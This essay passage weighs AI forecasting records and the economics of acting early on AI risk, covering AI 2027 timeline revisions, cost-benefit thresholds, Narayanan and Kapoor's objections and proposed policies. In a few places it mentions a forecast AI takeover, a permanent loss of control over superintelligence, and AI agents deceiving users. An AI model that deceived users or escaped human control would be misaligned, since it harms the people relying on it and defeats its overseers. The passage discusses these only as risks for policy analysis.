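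**Human-level driving** has partly arrived. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, but they still need human help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights that the cars blocked junctions. In May 2026, Waymo cut back its driving on motorways after safety incidents.

**AI doctors.** Etzioni wanted a system that could interview patients, weigh complications and cope with the unexpected. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) found that a Google chatbot diagnosed actors playing patients more accurately than primary-care doctors did when both communicated by text. The chatbot did not have to examine anyone or take responsibility for treatment, so this sign too has only partly appeared.

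**Deciding what to learn.** People notice what they are bad at, choose what to practise and judge whether it is working. Etzioni thought no machine came close to doing this. AI agents now run experiments and lead some of the work of building new models, but people still choose most of the goals, and METR's staff have not found AI's designs for new tests useful. The critic agreed in 2020 that this sign was probably more than ten years away, a forecast that already looks too cautious.

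Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Etzioni wrote that "until the canaries start dying, he is entirely correct". One of the warning signs Etzioni called canaries has now appeared and the others seem to be approaching, so by his own test it is no longer too early to pay attention. He also promised "ample time" to design off-switches after the first warning. The critic objected that two of the signs, AI doctors and machines that set their own learning goals, would appear only when human-level AI was already close. A reader of the essay quoted in *New article from Oren Etzioni* found some comfort in the same point, because engineers would have to solve limited versions of the safety problem before driverless cars or AI doctors could come into wide use.

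### How the dates in *AI 2027* moved

Many newspapers treated the title of *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, as a firm prediction. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later moved their dates back, these newspapers reported that they had postponed the end of humanity. *AI 2027* now includes a note that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were later. For example, someone might give AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 20 per cent in 2028 and the remaining 55 per cent in later years or never. The most likely year would be 2027, but the median, the date by which the chance reaches one half, would fall after 2028.

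AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives two authors' median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
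| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025, partly because it corrected its model and partly because progress was slower than in its AI 2027 scenario. In February 2026, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Outside forecasters at FutureSearch, who had expected slower progress from the start, noted that the project had moved towards their position.

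The forecast dates then moved earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. New models had kept to the fast trend in time horizons, and Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the horizon such a system would need from three years to one. By August they estimated that AI progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up research by an amount that the scenario had placed five months later, and they moved their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027.

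Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, and revisions in both directions are more reassuring than a date that always moves later. But the size of these revisions shows how little anyone knows, so a plan that works only if the group's latest date is right would be a bad one. In August, Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because three forecasting methods had given almost the same answer. Less than three months later, one report surprised the whole group.

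Others changed their forecasts after the same report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, writes that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. People will soon be able to check at least Christiano's warning.

### Whether the pattern is real

The tournament and Hinton's remark fit a pattern in which sceptics underrate what AI can do and alarmed forecasters overrate how fast it changes the world. Williams agrees about the sceptics. But the pattern has many exceptions. Worried forecasters also underrated progress before 2022, and *AI 2027* overrated it for 2025.

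Forecasters of AI's effects underrated how many people would use AI and how much they would pay for it. They overrated changes that require reorganising an institution or building something, such as replacing radiologists or opening chip factories. Participants in the 2022 tournament made the same mistake about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 32 times too high. People who don't fear AI therefore also overrate physical change, including the executives with products to sell who promised self-driving cars.

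The examples are also a biased sample. People remember Hinton's remark because it failed so visibly, and they interview Kokotajlo because his story came true. If 500 people had written such stories in 2021 and one in a hundred had come true by luck, five writers would look prophetic. Kokotajlo's second scenario has also stayed fairly close to events, which makes luck a weaker explanation, but he and his colleagues graded it themselves.

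Many of the alarming forecasts are for dates that have not yet arrived. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found that only four of eight major predictions in a well-known 2024 essay, which forecast AGI by 2027, could be judged. Three were on track, and one, that openly available models would fade, was clearly wrong. Forecasts of extinction are even harder to score, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. People would therefore see a long list of failed doomsday predictions whether or not the next one was right.

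Accuracy about the near future also does not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their worry about long-term risks. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended current trends. That rule would have predicted both rapidly growing time horizons and low unemployment, which supports forecasts from both sides, but it cannot predict when a trend will break.

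Collier observes that at almost any moment in history, it would have been correct to predict that no industrial revolution was coming. Kokotajlo answers that economic growth has itself sped up over the centuries, so the forecast depends on which trend one extends. In the past, new abilities took time to have effects largely because people had to adopt them. We would learn much less from that delay about systems that could install themselves in a firm and reorganise the work, and almost nothing about a system that caused harm before anyone had adopted it.

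One disagreement should be settled fairly soon. The tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent. The *AI 2027* forecasters give at least a 35 per cent chance that before 2028 AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything.

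## When it makes sense to act before the danger is here

Governments and companies have to decide now whether to prepare for dangerous AI, though forecasters may disagree for years about when it will arrive. Whether they can wait depends on how long preparation takes as well as how far today's systems are from being dangerous. Critics who think there is nothing useful to do yet usually point to the second factor.

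### Comparing two lengths of time

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell (2019) answered Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars by comparing superintelligent AI to a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. He argued that nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. He also thought the Mars comparison was a bad one, because companies are already spending heavily to make AI more capable. He likened this to planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

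The argument for acting early does not require superintelligence to be close. In his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Russell's timeline of about eighty years and notes that Russell seems to want only a few people to look into the problem.

The case for preparing now depends on the chance that the danger arrives within roughly the time preparation takes. That chance can be substantial even if current systems are harmless. If the danger comes much later, people can start later and still be ready, but if it comes sooner, each year of delay leaves them less prepared. Someone whose median forecast is 2050 may still see a 15 per cent chance of arrival within ten years. If preparation takes ten years, that 15 per cent is more relevant than the median.

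### Waiting for a clear sign

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that there will be no clear sign of danger from AGI. If he is right, we can't save resources by waiting for one before we prepare. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks the students with the actors were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, but he expects AGI to produce only signs that, like the smoke, somebody can always explain away.

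Yudkowsky adds that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to predict it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one. At a conference where most of a panel of leading AI researchers said AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

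People remember Wright and Fermi because they were wrong, but many others have correctly said that a technology was decades away. The lack of an alarm is also not evidence of danger. One commenter on the essay pointed out that the space industry has no alarm for an alien invasion either. Measurements such as METR's have given outsiders more knowledge of AI than Yudkowsky expected. But METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled did not lead people to agree on what to do, roughly as he predicted.

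His most practical point is that people who say nothing can be done until the danger is closer should be able to produce a schedule of what to do and when to start each part. If they can't, he suspects them of procrastinating.

### When acting now pays

Let *p* be the chance that the danger arrives within the lead time, *D* the loss if it does, *s* the share of that loss that preparation averts, and *C* the cost of preparing. Compared with doing nothing, acting now pays if

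*p* > *C* / (*s* × *D*)

Suppose AI puts ten million more Americans out of work, about the number in the milder version of Dario Amodei's forecast, and each loses $50,000 a year for five years. The total loss is $2.5 trillion. If a $100 billion programme of wage support and training would avert a fifth of that, it would save $500 billion, so the programme is worthwhile if the chance of these job losses is above 20 per cent.

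Doing the same calculation for extinction requires putting a dollar value on human life. At $1 million each, far less than American regulators use, eight billion lives are worth $8,000 trillion. If $100 billion of safety work would remove a tenth of the extinction risk, it is worth funding whenever that risk is above one in 8,000.

These inputs are invented, but with almost any plausible inputs, extinction would justify action at a far lower probability than unemployment would. The value of the safety work still depends heavily on *p*. With Ng's estimate of one in 10 million over a century, the same work would be worth at most $80 million. With Evan Hubinger's 10 per cent within ten years, it would be worth $80 trillion, a large part of the world's annual output.

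### The value of better information

So far the comparison has been with never acting, but people can also wait, learn more and then decide. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, uses a standard result in economics. If an investment is hard to reverse and its payoff is uncertain, a firm should require more than a small expected profit before committing, because the option to wait is valuable.

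The table assumes a 30 per cent chance of mass unemployment, and that two more years of data would show for certain whether it was coming. If it came, starting the $100 billion programme now would save $500 billion. Starting in two years would save $400 billion, or the full $500 billion if the government spent $5 billion on pilots now. Starting only after unemployment had risen would save $250 billion.

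| Choice | Calculation ($ billion) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Start the full programme now | 0.3 × 500 − 100 | $50 billion |
| Wait two years and start if the data confirm the danger | 0.3 × (400 − 100) | $90 billion |
| Run pilots now and decide in two years | 0.3 × (500 − 100) − 5 | $115 billion |
| Start only after unemployment has risen | 0.3 × (250 − 100) | $45 billion |

Starting the full programme now is better than doing nothing, but waiting is better still, because there is a 70 per cent chance that the government never has to spend the $100 billion. Starting now beats doing nothing if the chance of mass unemployment is above 20 per cent, but it beats waiting only if that chance is above 50 per cent. The pilots are better than either starting now or waiting at any chance between 5 and 95 per cent.

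The value of waiting changes the answer much less for extinction. If waiting two years again loses a fifth of the benefit, the threshold for acting now rises from one in 8,000 to about one in 1,600, which is still very low. A late response to unemployment also recovers part of the loss, but no response is possible after extinction.

Both calculations make waiting look better than it is, because they assume that two years would settle the question, which is optimistic even for jobs. For loss of control, two more years might bring only more inconclusive evidence, so waiting would lose time and teach little. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in climate policy. Waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better when they learn slowly and a tipping point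 could come soon. The job market currently looks more like the first case, while AI that was rapidly improving itself would be closer to the second.

### Whether anyone can know the probability

Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like these. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. AI catastrophe has no comparable record and no precise model, so they regard the published probabilities as personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

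The philosopher Huw Price thinks decisions about risk often have to rest on poor numbers. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he uses the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100. There were no large trials to show who was right, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Price argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious airline accidents, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI.

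Ng puts the chance of extinction at one in 10 million, but that estimate could be wrong. If there is even a one in 1,000 chance that Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent is right, the overall risk is at least one in 10,000, a thousand times Ng's figure. Dismissing the risk requires extreme confidence in a low estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument suggests that nobody should have that confidence.

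However, a huge potential loss can make almost any precaution look worthwhile. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that even at the low risk it attributes to Yann LeCun, society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year to avoid extinction. That calculation assumes the spending would eliminate the risk, which no known safety programme is guaranteed to do.

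Some precautions could also backfire. Suppose a rule has a 60 per cent chance of cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by a tenth. On average it cuts the risk by only 2 per cent, so the probability of extinction needed to justify it is five times as high as for a rule certain to cut the risk by a tenth. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the rule can't be justified however probable extinction is. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations could make catastrophe more likely, so in their view even a high estimate of the danger would not be enough to justify the restriction.

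### The case for waiting

Rules written early may fit the wrong technology. A law based on the Stanford panel's 2016 report would probably have regulated specialised programs one application at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation can lock in such categories. For example, developers of general models cannot comply with a rule that makes them responsible for every use, because they cannot foresee every use.

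Strict controls may also concentrate power. If only a few licensed companies can build the best models, competition falls, and a flaw in one model affects all the products that rely on it. Fewer researchers have the access they need to study the models' safety. Kapoor and Narayanan add in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that such controls would have to keep expanding, because rivals can match the leading models within months. They point to the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually reversed those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

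False alarms also do harm. If governments took drastic action against a catastrophe expected in 2027 and none came, voters might ignore a better-supported warning in 2032. People could not easily tell whether the measures had worked or the danger had never been real.

Finally, safety research on imagined systems may not transfer to real ones. Russell's warning about badly specified goals does not obviously apply to programs that predict text, which is how today's leading systems began, but it is still relevant because companies now also train those systems to score well on checkable tasks. Even so, some research is easier once the system exists. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which studies how fast to develop AI when nobody knows how productive safety research will be, allows for research becoming more productive over time and for knowledge transferring imperfectly. Both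 are reasons to delay a pause until it would do more good, provided it is still possible to call one then.

These are good reasons to be careful about restrictions that would be hard to undo, but weaker reasons to put off building expertise. METR could assess Anthropic this autumn only because it had already spent years developing tests and hiring people who could run them.

### The evidence dilemma

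The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations. Its senior advisers include Russell, Daron Acemoglu and Narayanan, who disagree about much else.

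*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that in complex systems, decisive evidence may appear only once intervening has become more expensive or less effective. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies to AI, allows governments to act against the worst outcomes without conclusive evidence, but calls for the methods that cost least.

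Narayanan and Kapoor suggest two ways to act under this uncertainty. One is to adopt policies that produce evidence, such as requirements to report harmful incidents. The other is to build resilience, a society's ability to absorb a shock and keep working. For example, laboratories that make DNA to order could screen those orders better, which would make biological attacks harder whether or not the attacker used AI. Hospitals and power grid operators could fix their security flaws before attackers find them.

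They call many of these measures "no regret" policies because the measures would help however AI develops. But they acknowledge that releasing models openly and promoting competition, which would strengthen society if AI turns out to be a normal technology, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

Resilience is a very good answer to job losses and to most cyberattacks, which societies can survive and learn from. It is a less convincing answer to a permanent loss of control. It also takes time to build, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American policy on resilience has been underwhelming so far, even where people with opposing views of AI agree on what to do. Anyone who prefers resilience to restrictions therefore has a reason to start early.

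### Whether distant fears crowd out present harms

Critics also object that talk of distant dangers takes attention away from present harms. In May 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter, two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to focus on today's problems instead of science fiction. Price quotes a *Nature* editorial published soon afterwards, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that a global priority must be urgent as well as important, and contrasted AI with the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. But a distant problem can be urgent if preparing for it takes long enough.

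In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in 2024.

| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February | 3,000 in the United States |
| 2 | May | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain |
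| 3 | June | 4,800 in the United States |

Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

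Reading about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

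One result in the second study did suggest distraction. People who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses, and the larger third study found no such effect.

The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people stop caring about bias, misinformation or job losses. They do not test the effect on budgets and parliamentary time, which are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results leave open whether these fears affect funding, expertise or regulators' attention. This matters for Ethan Mollick's complaint, which was partly about neglected policies. Even if voters can worry about several risks at once, a minister with time for only one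 AI bill may have to choose between them.

Critics such as Gary Marcus also blame talk of extinction for drawing investment into AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting boom increased the fears. It also questions whether more investment would necessarily distract from present harms.

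The same measure can sometimes address both current AI problems and future dangers. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that addressing current problems could also help prevent extinction. For instance, a rule requiring companies to report when their AI agents deceive users would protect customers now and provide evidence about more dangerous deception later. Measures that address only a distant danger compete more with current problems for attention.

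### Which measures depend on short timelines

Some proposals would be worthwhile even if superintelligence and mass unemployment were decades away. Tawil recommends collecting better data and piloting wage insurance and short training courses. The US Census Bureau's main survey on AI asks firms only whether they have adopted it or plan to, so Tawil wants the Department of Labor to explore getting more detailed figures from AI developers and payroll companies. Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a new one at lower pay. Research on workers displaced by foreign trade suggests this insurance raises their long-term earnings, whereas the benefits of one large retraining programme faded, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete.

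*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, calls for more transparency and reporting from leading developers to improve safety. Mittelstadt and Wachter describe a more drastic proposal, a March 2023 open letter signed by Elon Musk and others that called for a temporary halt to development.

| Measure | Who proposes it | Value if the danger is decades away |
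|---|---|---|
| Better data on AI and employment | Tawil | High for the cost |
| Pilots of wage insurance and training | Tawil | Helps people who lose jobs for any reason |
| Reporting by AI developers | Singapore Consensus; Narayanan and Kapoor | Reveals faults in current systems |
| Outside audits and protection for safety researchers | Accepted by both camps, according to Kapoor and Narayanan | Reveals faults in current systems |
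| Defences against cyberattacks and disease | Narayanan and Kapoor | Works against attackers without AI too |
| Limits on which models companies can release | Derek Thompson, without details | Delays useful products, with less to gain |
| A temporary halt to frontier development | Signatories of the 2023 letter | Very costly, and may come too early to help |

A halt needs much stronger evidence than the other measures. If it cost $10 trillion in delayed benefits and averted a tenth of the risk of extinction, it would be worthwhile if the chance of extinction were above 1.25 per cent. If waiting two years would settle whether the danger is real, but a halt would then bring a fifth less benefit, halting now would be better than waiting only if that chance were above about 6 per cent. Hubinger's estimate is above both figures and Ng's is far below them. The halt would also have to give researchers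 enough time to make AI safer, and nobody knows how much they need.

There are options between a halt and doing nothing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites research by Koh and Sanguanmoo showing that an adaptive speed limit on a new technology gives the best protection in the worst case, however people learn about its dangers. Tawil similarly wants researchers to define thresholds that would trigger stronger action on jobs. For example, a government might decide in advance to expand wage insurance nationally if unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI stayed two points above its usual level for six months. That would meet Yudkowsky's demand for a schedule and let officials act before everyone agreed that the danger was real.

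Governments could prepare for a halt to AI development without calling one. They would need to agree on what would trigger it, how to check that companies and other countries were complying, and when it would end. Those negotiations could take years, so a government that might want a halt in 2030 has good reason to begin them now.
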